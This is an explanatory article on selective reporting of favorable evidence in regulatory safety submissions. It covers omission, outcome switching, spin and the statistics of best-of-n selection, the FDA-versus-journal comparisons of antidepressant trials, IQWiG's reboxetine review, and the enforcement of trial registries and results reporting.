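# Selective reporting of favorable evidence in regulatory safety submissions

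## What selective reporting is and how it misleads a reviewer

Selective reporting means choosing what to report, or how to report it, based on whether the results are favorable. It matters especially in safety regulation because the companies responsible for drugs, chemicals, cars, nuclear reactors and AI systems do much of the testing themselves, and regulators and the public learn the results largely from them. Most of what researchers know about the practice comes from medicine. A drug trial produces a dated plan, an internal report, a journal article and often a regulator's review, and anyone who has two of these documents can compare them to see what was left out.

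### Who runs the tests and who reads them

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to test it and send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists review it. The FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved* states that the company is responsible for both the testing and the submission. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states that the agency's drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself", although it does some limited research on standards. The company is called the developer, or the sponsor in drug trials. A safety submission is the evidence a developer gives a regulator to show that its product is acceptably safe.

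There is a decent case for having the developer test its own product, since it knows the product best and pays for the tests, so the taxpayer does not have to. But the arrangement limits what a reviewer can do. Although FDA staff can redo a calculation or dispute an interpretation, and sometimes reach different conclusions than the company from the same data, they cannot ask about a study they do not know exists.

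The main protection against selective reporting is a protocol, a study plan written before anyone knows the results. It names a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the study succeeded. The more specific the protocol is, the more it protects. The handbook of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, distinguishes between an outcome domain (such as depression), a specific measurement of it (the score on the Hamilton rating scale six weeks after treatment starts) and an analysis (the difference between the groups in the average change of that score). If a protocol lists only "pain", with no scale or time of measurement, the developer can choose both after seeing the results.

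### The forms it takes

The easiest form of selective reporting to detect, at least for someone with a list of the studies that began, is a study that the developer never reports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do, gives the example of a team that runs three trials of an AI tool and publishes only the one that comes out well. When the missing report is a journal article, researchers call this publication bias. They have measured it by taking lists of studies from ethics committees, conference proceedings and regulators' files and searching the journals for each study. On average, studies with positive results are more likely to have been published, according to Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020) in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other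 reporting biases in meta-analyses*.

In outcome switching, a developer reports a different primary outcome from the one in the protocol and does not mention the change. For example, the protocol may specify a measurement at 24 hours, while the article reports one at one hour. A reviewer has to compare the two documents to find the switch. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) caution in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that investigators sometimes change an outcome for good scientific reasons, so a mismatch does not by itself show bias. The reviewer also has to find out when the change happened, what reason the investigators gave, and whether the change made the result more favorable.

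Sometimes the developer reports an unfavorable result but describes it as a success, which researchers call spin. For example, when a drug fails on its primary outcome, the developer may still recommend it in the conclusion because a subgroup did well. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* lists other forms of spin, including treating a failure to find a difference as proof that two treatments work equally well. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) counted 11 trials that the FDA had viewed as negative or questionable but that journal articles presented as positive. A checklist of planned outcomes may not flag spin, since every planned number can be present, so the reviewer has to read the tables and form a judgment.

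A favorable choice of analysis or data within a single study is even harder to detect, because the protocol may have left the choice open, in which case nothing in the report contradicts it. For example, researchers might measure pain on three scales and report only the scale on which the drug did best. Cochrane lists many such choices, including which follow-up date to report, whether to use the doctor's or the patient's ratings, which cut-points to use when turning a continuous score into categories, and which patient characteristics to adjust for.

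How an outcome is defined can greatly change a trial's result. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 exercise in which researchers reanalyzed one randomized trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment made no difference, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. So the same trial could support a large effect or hardly any. The exercise did not show that the original investigators had picked their definition for the result it gave.

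Delayed reporting is hard to detect before the regulator's decision, when the results could still affect it. Suppose a trial ends in March, the regulator approves the product in June, and the bad results arrive in September. In June, the withheld study looks the same as one still in progress. By the end of the year, every study has a report, so an auditor who checks only for missing reports will find nothing wrong. Page and colleagues cite several investigations in which positive results were published sooner than negative ones (time-lag bias), though the size of the gap varies between areas of medicine.

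The last kind is the falsified record, in which the file misstates what the developer measured or did. For instance, the utility that owns Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant told its regulator that it chose earthquake data by one method but used another. Comparing documents doesn't help if they all contain the same falsehood, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the file, such as raw instrument readings or a witness. This order of difficulty is only rough, because a clumsy forgery is easier to spot than a clever choice of scale.

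Omission, unlike falsification, doesn't require a false statement. A developer can leave out a study, an outcome or an analysis while every number in the file stays accurate. Page and colleagues illustrate this with an invented city that votes on whether to ban cheering at its football stadium. Officials forge no ballots and declare a narrow win for the ban, but they have withheld voting forms from a tenth of the electorate, in an area that overwhelmingly opposed it. A recount with the missing votes reverses the result.

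Omitting evidence is morally different from fabricating it, but the reviewer's first concern is that both produce a file that is wrong yet consistent with itself. A reviewer who looks only for contradictions will pass it. The difference matters to the reviewer when choosing a remedy, because more documents will tend to expose an omission, whereas a developer that has falsified one record can falsify the next.

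Selective reporting does not require bad intent. *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* counts unintentional withholding as reporting bias too. Cochrane also points out that investigators can select in the opposite direction, emphasizing a harm because they expect it to appeal to a leading journal.

### The arithmetic of reporting the best result

The size of the error that selection introduces is easy to work out in simple cases. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below 0.05. A test of a drug that does nothing will therefore come out "significant" 5% of the time by chance. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests of such a drug. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, about 36%, and the chance that at least one comes out significant is

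1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Nearly two times in three, then, the developer will have an accurately calculated, significant result to report for a useless drug.

A study can easily include 20 tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups, which makes 48 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91%. Outcomes in the same group of people tend to move together, which lowers that chance. If 20 tests overlapped completely, it would be 5%, the same as for a single test, so the chance in real studies usually falls between 5% and the figure for independent tests.

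Selective reporting distorts measurements as well as tests. If a developer measures a risk score ten times, each reading might equal the true value plus a random error that follows the normal bell curve. The errors tend to cancel in the average of all ten readings, but the lowest reading is the one with the most favorable error. On average, it lies 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the error in a single reading.

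In a hypothetical case, a product's score must not exceed 50, but its true score is 55, so it should fail. Readings have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer took one reading and submitted it, the product would pass 16% of the time. If the developer took ten readings and submitted only the lowest, the product would pass 82% of the time, and the average submitted score would be 47.3.

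| Number of tests or readings | Chance of at least one false "significant" result | Average distance of the lowest reading below the truth (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |

Selective reporting inflates claims of benefit in the same way. Trials often express a benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the treated and control groups, usually measured in standard deviations of the patients' scores. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone moves the effect size by about 0.14 in either direction. A developer that measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and reports only the best will show, on average, an effect size of about 0.22.

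A skeptical reader can correct for selective reporting only if they know how many results there were to choose from. Suppose a submission reports a score of 47 for the product in the invented case. If the developer took one reading, 47 is the best estimate and the product passes. If 47 was the lowest of ten readings, a fair correction adds 7.7 points and the product fails. If it was the lowest of twenty, the correction is 9.3 points. The submission looks the same in all three cases. Asking the developer to repeat the exercise would not help much, because the lowest of ten readings varies less from one round to the next than a single reading does (its standard deviation is about 0.59 times that of a single reading). The repeated figures would agree fairly well, and all of them would tend to be too low.

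The same problem affects p-values. A p-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme 3% of the time, if there was only one test. If it was the smallest of 20 p-values, chance alone would produce one at least that small 46% of the time. A reader can correct for this only if they know about all 20 tests. They could, for example, require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%.

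The American Statistical Association holds as a principle that valid conclusions from p-values require knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they selected the ones they reported (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). Knowing the number of analyses may not be enough, because a researcher can still select a favorable result by looking over the data, seeing where the groups differ, and running a single test there.

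The FDA generally expects results from two well-designed trials, to guard against a first success that was due to chance or bias. If a drug is useless, the probability that both of two trials are significant is 0.25%. If the developer runs ten trials and submits the best two, the probability that both are significant rises to 8.6%. Requiring a second trial therefore protects well against chance only if the agency knows about the other eight.

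### What to ask of a submission

Even when a reviewer knows that a trial exists, a summary of it may hide the choices made inside it. Two other kinds of record give more detail. A clinical study report is the full account of a trial written for regulators, often thousands of pages long. Individual participant data are the records of each person in the trial, from which someone else can recalculate the results. The conclusion can depend on which record is used. Page and colleagues cite an analysis of a pain treatment in which the treatment appeared effective or ineffective depending on whether the researchers used journal articles, conference abstracts, regulatory documents or individual participant data.

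Older studies and studies outside medicine may have no protocol to consult. In such cases, Cochrane advises comparing the methods section of a report with its results, and comparing different papers about the same trial. Page and colleagues suggest asking what any competent investigator would have measured. For example, a shoulder trial that gives no figures for pain invites suspicion because pain is a defining symptom of shoulder disorders. Whether a reviewer may assume that a missing result was unfavorable depends on what the developer had to disclose.

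The order of the checks matters, since a reviewer cannot compare a study with its protocol before knowing that the study took place, and there is little point in reanalyzing data from the two trials on the table if eight others are missing. A reviewer would ask:

1. Which tests did the developer start, and is there a result for every one of them?
2. Do the reported outcomes, time points and analyses match the protocol, and does the developer explain every change?
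3. Does the full study report agree with the summary?
4. Does an independent analysis of the individual participant data give the same answer?
5. When did the first sign of each harm appear, and when did the developer tell the regulator?
6. Do the records describe what actually happened?

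## Comparing the regulator's files with the published trials of antidepressants

Researchers can use the FDA's files to identify unpublished trials of drugs sold in the United States. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application and specify the methods in advance. It must then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and four colleagues used these files to measure how much the journals exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants.

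### How the comparison works

The team started with the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Four were on the agency's website, and colleagues who had requested the other eight under the Freedom of Information Act supplied paper copies. The team used these reviews to list every randomized, double-blind trial that compared one of the drugs with a placebo as a short-term treatment for depression, keeping only the doses that the FDA later approved. The list included 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

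They then recorded the FDA's verdict on each trial, so they did not have to decide for themselves which trials had succeeded. A trial was positive if the drug beat the placebo on the protocol's primary outcome. The team called a trial questionable if, for example, the result on the primary outcome was not significant but the results on several secondary outcomes were.

Next they searched for a published article on each trial in PubMed (a database of medical articles), the reference lists of reviews and Cochrane's register of trials. If they found nothing, they contacted the manufacturer, and as a last resort sent a certified letter with a deadline for reply. They counted a trial as unpublished only after taking these steps. They matched articles to trials by drug, dose, number of patients, duration, any comparison drug and the name of the principal investigator. Few articles identified a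 primary outcome, so the team used the first comparison of drug and placebo that each article reported.

Finally, they put both sets of results on one scale. Neither the FDA reviews nor the articles gave averages and standard deviations consistently, so the team worked backward from the p-values. A p-value and the number of patients together determine the t statistic, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. The effect size is then

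g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo).

For example, a trial with 75 patients in each group and a p-value of 0.03 has a t statistic of about 2.19 and an effect size of about 0.36. With a p-value of 0.30, the effect size would be about 0.17. Some sources gave only a range, such as "p<0.05", so the team had to use a rule to choose a value. This makes the effect sizes less certain than the counts.

### How 51% became 94%

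| FDA verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. Only 51 of the trials appeared in journal articles, where 48 of them (94%) looked positive.

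Omission accounts for about half of that rise. If the 23 trials had still gone unpublished but every published article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials would have looked positive, or 73%. The rest of the rise comes from 11 trials that journals presented as successes despite the FDA's assessment. Nine of those articles omitted the result for the planned primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result (the outcome switching described earlier).

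Effect sizes were also larger in the published trials. In the FDA's data, the average was 0.37 for trials that reached a journal and 0.15 for those that did not. The average for all the trials was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.27 to 0.35. The average in the journals was 0.41, about a third higher. Omitting the unpublished trials raised the figure from 0.31 to 0.37, and differences between the articles and the FDA's account of the same trials raised it to 0.41. Fluoxetine (Prozac) had no unpublished trials, yet its effect size was 14% higher in the journals than in the FDA's data.

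All 12 drugs looked better in the journals than in the FDA's files. The increase in effect size ranged from 11% for controlled-release paroxetine (0.32 to 0.36) to 69% for nefazodone (0.26 to 0.44), a spread wide enough that it could change how the drugs ranked. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought sertraline (Zoloft) was stronger than escitalopram (Lexapro), at 0.42 against 0.36, but in the FDA's data it was weaker, at 0.26 against 0.31. The estimates for single drugs are too imprecise to show which of the two is really better.

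Inflated effect sizes also lead researchers to plan trials that are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, a trial needs about 95 patients per group. If the true effect is 0.31, it needs about 165 per group, and a trial with only 95 will miss the effect more than 40% of the time.

A trial can miss statistical significance even when the drug works, so the fact that half of the trials were not positive does not mean that antidepressants fail half the time. The typical trial had about 150 patients. With 75 in each group, the measured effect size has to reach about 0.32 to be significant, so a drug whose true effect is 0.31 will reach significance slightly less than half the time. Shakil and Schimmack's *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies* made a similar check on the FDA data and found that 53% of the trials had succeeded, close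 to the 56% predicted from the trials' estimated statistical power. When Turner's team pooled the trials of each drug, every drug beat the placebo.

### The repeat on newer drugs

In 2022 Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. There were 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA again judged half of the trials positive. The team called a trial transparently published if it appeared in a journal with a conclusion matching the FDA's. All 15 positive trials met that test, as did 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). The team's updated figure for negative trials of the older drugs was 4 of 37 (11%).

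Of the eight negative trials that failed the test, six were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in an article that pooled them. The article handled dropouts with a different method from the planned one, which made the pooled result significant. It reported that result in the abstract but did not report that the two trials had failed separately until the fifth page of the results.

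The pooled effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. This gap of 0.05 is half the gap for the older drugs, and it comes from desvenlafaxine and vilazodone alone. Of vilazodone's seven trials, only the two positive ones were published in journals. Low doses may explain some of the five negative results, since no patient in three of those trials took more than 20 mg a day, while both positive trials used 40 mg. But journal readers could not weigh that explanation without knowing that the trials existed.

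When the team kept only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the gap disappeared, with both figures at 0.33. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the FDA chooses which doses to approve partly by how well they did in the trials, so the analysis excludes many of the unpublished failures.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The odds of transparent publication were 6.6 times as high for the newer trials, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 26.4. The trials were also not independent, since one company may decide whether and how all the trials of its drug are published. Without vilazodone, the share of negative trials published transparently would be 7 of 10. The comparison also could not show what caused the improvement. Laws requiring companies to register trials may have helped, but so may lawsuits and the publicity that followed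 the 2008 paper.

Thirty trials of one class of drug are weak evidence about other products, or about drugs approved since 2013. Researchers who applied similar methods to drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found reporting bias there too, though less of it. Both antidepressant comparisons also covered only benefits, and only trials that companies ran before approval. A company that published its failed trials might still play down the side effects.

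The count of unpublished trials also depends on the date of the search. *The safety and efficacy of vortioxetine for acute treatment* (Meeker, Herink and colleagues, 2015) found three of 11 vortioxetine trials unpublished. By the 2022 comparison, all nine vortioxetine trials in the FDA's file had been published, three of them in articles dated 2015.

### What the comparison leaves unsettled

Turner's team could not tell why the trials were missing. The companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them. The team also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared only in those articles. Rejection by journals does less to explain the 11 articles that presented a failed trial as a success, because whoever wrote them had to focus on a different result.

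The FDA had the unfavorable trials in its files and approved the drugs anyway, so the comparison did not show that the companies had deceived the agency. The FDA usually expects two successful trials, and it can approve a drug even if other trials fail. Doctors, patients and other researchers, however, had only part of the evidence.

The FDA's public files also had gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues requested the files on six antidepressants. The released reviews omitted the average improvement for nine trials, in all of which the drug had not significantly outperformed the placebo. The researchers found four of the nine on a company's website. The other five concerned sertraline and citalopram, and the team excluded both drugs because including only the trials with figures would have reintroduced the bias they were trying to avoid.

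Kirsch and his colleagues analyzed 35 trials of four antidepressants. Patients who took a drug improved by 9.6 points on the Hamilton depression scale and those who took a placebo improved by 7.8, a difference of 1.8 points, or an effect size of 0.32. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines, had used 3 points, or an effect size of 0.50, as its criterion for a clinically significant benefit. Kirsch and his colleagues concluded that there was little evidence for prescribing antidepressants to any but the most severely depressed patients.

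Turner and Rosenthal (2008), in *Efficacy of antidepressants*, pointed out that this effect size was almost identical to their own 0.31, yet they had concluded that each drug worked better than a placebo. According to Psychiatric News' *Experts Dispute Report Critical of Antidepressants*, they objected to the NICE criterion because it turns a continuous measure into a yes or no, so that a drug at 0.51 counts as effective and one at 0.49 does not. The basis for the 0.5 cutoff is also weak. Yarkoni (2011), in *what aspirin can tell us about the efficacy of antidepressants*, quotes an account in which Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed 0.5 as a "medium" effect, admitted that he had picked his benchmarks by intuition.

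The two teams disagreed about how large a benefit has to be before it is worth having, which a complete set of trials cannot settle. Missing trials do not explain the disagreement, because both teams worked from the FDA's files and got nearly the same result. Even the inflated journal figure of 0.41 falls short of 0.50. Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the same data in *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants* and disputed the separate claim about severe depression.

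### Reboxetine: an assessor without a list

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), an independent body that advises the committee deciding what public health insurance covers, set out to assess reboxetine, an antidepressant sold by Pfizer. Germany and Britain had approved the drug in 1997, but the United States declined to approve it in 2001. Unlike Turner's team, which had a list of trials and looked for the articles, IQWiG had some articles and needed a list of the trials.

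IQWiG asked Pfizer to sign an agreement to list all its reboxetine trials, published or not, supply full documents for the trials IQWiG selected, and allow IQWiG to publish the results. The list came first so that IQWiG rather than Pfizer would choose the trials to assess.

Pfizer did not provide a complete list of reboxetine trials. IQWiG learned from review articles that some were missing, and it traced at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer concealing reboxetine data, says IQWiG* (2009), key information was missing for nine of the 16. Because it lacked data on almost two-thirds of the patients, IQWiG said in its preliminary report that it could not meaningfully assess the drug, and it publicly accused Pfizer of concealing data. Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data, which IQWiG's *Law must prescribe obligation to publish all clinical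 trials* (2010) attributes to "massive public pressure".

Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analyzed 13 short-term trials with 4,098 patients, and 74% of the patient data had never been published. Seven trials had usable figures for remission, defined as a depression score below a set threshold at the end of the trial. In the only one of the seven that had been properly published, 48% of patients on reboxetine reached remission, compared with 27% on placebo. Among all patients in the other six, the rates were 42% on reboxetine and 41% on placebo.

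The odds ratio for remission was 2.51 in the published trial alone but 1.17 across all seven trials, with a confidence interval (0.91 to 1.51) that included 1, meaning no difference. Eyding and colleagues also found that reboxetine did worse than SSRIs, a commonly prescribed class of antidepressants, and that 12% of patients on reboxetine quit because of side effects, compared with 6% on placebo. They judged the drug ineffective overall and potentially harmful. One trial in hospital patients did show a large benefit, but it had only about 50 participants. In September 2010 the committee that IQWiG advises decided to exclude reboxetine from reimbursement.

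Pfizer or its predecessors did not necessarily hide all of this from the German regulator in 1997. Nine of the 13 trials finished in 1998 or later, so even a complete approval file from 1997 could not have contained them and would have been badly out of date a few years later.

### Repeating the method in another field

A reviewer of crash tests or toxicity studies who wants to copy this method most needs a list of tests that does not depend on their results. Ideally, someone other than the developer compiled it before the results came in. If no such list exists, the reviewer can follow IQWiG, which pieced together a partial list from passing references, demanded the full one, and refused to reach a verdict without it. Refusing puts pressure on the developer only if the developer needs the verdict. Sometimes a legal settlement or order produces the list. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and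 Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) could study every paroxetine trial GlaxoSmithKline had sponsored because the company had to post all its results online.

The reviewer also needs a criterion for success set before each test, and enough figures to put the results on a common scale. Statistical corrections are a poor substitute for the list. Shakil and Schimmack describe one that reduced the journals' effect size from 0.41 to 0.29, close to the FDA's 0.31, but it assumes that bias explains why small studies show larger effects, and there may be other reasons. Without the FDA's files, nobody could have known that the corrected figure was about right.

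Each test needs an identifier that stays with it from the plan to the final report. Turner's team had to match the older trials to published papers by dose, size and investigator, which is slow and can lead to errors. Many of the newer trials had a number in a public registry, but all six that were never published lacked one, as did two of the 24 that were published.

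## Trial registries and the duty to post results

A trial registry is a public, dated list of trials. Developers enter each trial before it starts and add its results later. The trial stays on the list even if the developer never reports it. A registry gives every reader the kind of list that Turner's team found in the FDA's files and that IQWiG had to demand from Pfizer.

Developers have to register each trial before it starts, when they do not yet know whether they will want to hide the result. A developer that lists its trials only after seeing the results can leave out the failures, and nobody outside the company will notice the gap.

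### One entry, from registration to results

The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company registers a trial of a blood pressure drug in February 2024 and receives a permanent number beginning with "NCT". By May 2026, when the company posts the results, the main fields have changed:

| Field | At registration (February 2024) | With results (May 2026) |
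|---|---|---|
| Start date | March 4, 2024 (planned) | March 11, 2024 |
| Primary outcome | Change in systolic pressure at 12 weeks | Change in systolic pressure at 6 weeks |
| Number of patients | 300 (planned) | 212 |
| Primary completion date | June 2025 (planned) | June 20, 2025 |

A reviewer would first compare the trial's start date with its registration date. Here the company registered the trial before it started, so it could not have waited to see how the trial went before deciding whether to list it.

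The drop from 300 patients to 212 needs an explanation. Recruitment may have been slow, or someone may have looked at the data early and stopped the trial when the results looked favorable.

The current version of the entry lists only the six-week outcome, but the registry keeps every earlier version. In this example, the history shows that the company changed the outcome from 12 weeks to 6 in July 2025, after it had collected all the data. The timing is suspicious, but if the trial was still blinded, the company may not have known which patients had taken the drug. The reviewer should ask when the company learned which patients had taken it.

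The primary completion date is the day researchers take the last measurement needed for the primary outcome. The legal deadline for posting results runs from that date, so this company has until June 20, 2026. The developer itself enters the date and can revise it, and postponing the date also postpones the deadline.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), the posted results tables must show how many participants entered and left each group, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the adverse events. Since 2017, developers have also had to attach the protocol and statistical analysis plan. This information is useful, but it does not let readers recalculate the results from individual patients' records.

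### How registration became a duty

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 under a 1997 law that covered only trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. At first, sponsors could not post results on it.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, alleging that it had run at least five trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents but published only one, Study 329. GlaxoSmithKline settled that August for $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement required it, but no other company, to post summaries of its trials online.

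The next step came from journal editors, who had no legal powers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a new policy in September 2004. If a trial began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, their journals would consider it only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to about 23,000. But the editors required investigators only to register trials, not to post results, and a developer that never meant to publish a trial could ignore the policy without consequence.

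Congress made posting results a legal duty in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, and a 2016 rule set out the details. The developer must post results within a year of the primary completion date. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* points out that this applies even if the product never reaches the market. The law covers trials that test FDA-regulated drugs or devices and have a connection to the United States, such as an American test site. It exempts Phase 1 trials, which are usually the first in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. A developer seeking approval can apply for more time.

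These limits leave out most trials. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, The Good Men Project's reprint of an article from the magazine Undark, estimated in 2021 that a little less than a quarter of all trials fall under the law. The government also read the law as excluding many older trials of products that the FDA approved only after the trial had ended. A federal court rejected that reading in February 2020, in *Seife v. HHS*. As a result, Certara, which sells drug development services, warned developers that entries that had complied with the law might no longer comply.

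The European Union adopted its Clinical Trials Regulation in 2014, but the rules applied only from January 2022, when the shared database was ready. Developers apply through that database for permission to run a drug trial, so trials are registered before they start. Developers must post a summary of the results and a version for laypeople within a year of the trial's end. If they seek approval for the drug, they must also post the full clinical study report within 30 days of the decision.

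### Compliance in 2026

On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed the National Library of Medicine's quality check. The agency estimated that 29.6% of the studies that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Other estimates differ. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, which advocates for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker that puts the share of trials with missing results at 21.5%. The group blames the law's wording, which forces FDA staff to check each trial's file to decide whether the duty applies. The Good Men Project's article mentions an analysis in which as many as 59% of covered trials missed the deadline. That figure is compatible with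 the lower ones because it includes trials that posted their results late. Delays are common even for drugs that win approval. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded one year. Some of those delays may have been legal, because developers seeking approval can get extensions.

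The FDA can fine a developer that does not report results, but only after two 30-day waits. It first sends a pre-notice, which gives the developer 30 days to comply. If the developer does not, the FDA publishes a formal notice of noncompliance and waits another 30 days. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the maximum fine was then $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day they continued after the notice period. Clinical Trials Arena now puts the daily figure at over $10,000. At that rate, a further year's delay would cost more than $3.65 million.

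The FDA has never imposed such a fine. By April 24, 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). A freedom of information request described by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, turned up only 58 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2021, which implies that the pace has since risen from about seven a year to about 35. At the faster rate, the agency would still need more than 80 years to send one for each of the 3,000 trials in the March mailing.

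The formal notices seem to work. The biotechnology company Acceleron Pharma had not answered an earlier letter, but it posted the results of a negative study within a day of receiving the first notice in April 2021, according to RAPS. It probably had the results ready. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists eight recipients and no penalties. It shows a response letter for six of the recipients, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice.

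Daily fines begin only after a notice has gone unanswered for 30 days, so a developer can miss the deadline by years, post results when the notice comes, and pay nothing. An Oxford compliance tracker's estimate that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines is therefore misleading. To collect anything like that, the agency would first have had to send thousands of notices and have the recipients ignore them.

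The FDA followed the March letters with at least two formal notices, sent to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). That brings the total to at least ten. An earlier FDA pre-notice to Duchesnay concerned a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Doctors have few trials to consult about such patients, so a missing one matters more than it would for a common painkiller.

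It is too early to say how many of the 3,000 trials now have results because of the letters. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check. It expects hundreds of new postings, though it had urged the FDA to send such letters and so has a stake in their success. Europe offers some support for this expectation. Reporting there rose substantially after the regulator began sending reminder emails, although it had no power to enforce them, according to *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*, an opinion piece in Sensible Medicine. However, a study by TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, not yet peer-reviewed, found that about half of European trials still missed the deadline in the EU's newer database.

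### Why results go missing

When Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the letters, he accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think this is true of a limited number of cases and that most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it was. Some sponsors have gone out of business. Two lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) add that many researchers think of journal publication and forget that posting is a separate duty. Lawyers who advise companies have reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but Bruckner, who has no such reason, also says that some results are overlooked. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities than the lack of any career reward for reporting a failed treatment.

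The 29.6% figure measures how many results are missing, but selective reporting depends on which ones are missing, so the figure cannot settle whether reporting was selective. If developers lost results at random, the registry would be less useful but would not be biased toward their products. Random loss probably does not explain all the missing results, since a researcher has more reason to follow up on a late report when the treatment worked. A reader who finds a trial with no results should therefore ask the developer why and not assume that the drug failed.

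### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large cardiovascular trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Kaplan and Irvin chose trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year because investigators publish nearly all trials of that size, which limits publication bias. They recalculated the main result of each of the 55 trials in the same way and counted it as null if the confidence interval included no effect.

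Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials had an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier trials did.

Kaplan and Irvin also found a plausible mechanism. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present one of those as the main finding, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, depending on how many of the 12 also showed a benefit on the primary outcome. That range is close to the rate before 2000.

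Several other explanations fit less well. The later trials used a placebo about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so they did not face tougher comparisons. Nearly all the treatments had already passed earlier studies and won FDA approval, so researchers had not run out of promising drugs. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made results more favorable if it had any effect.

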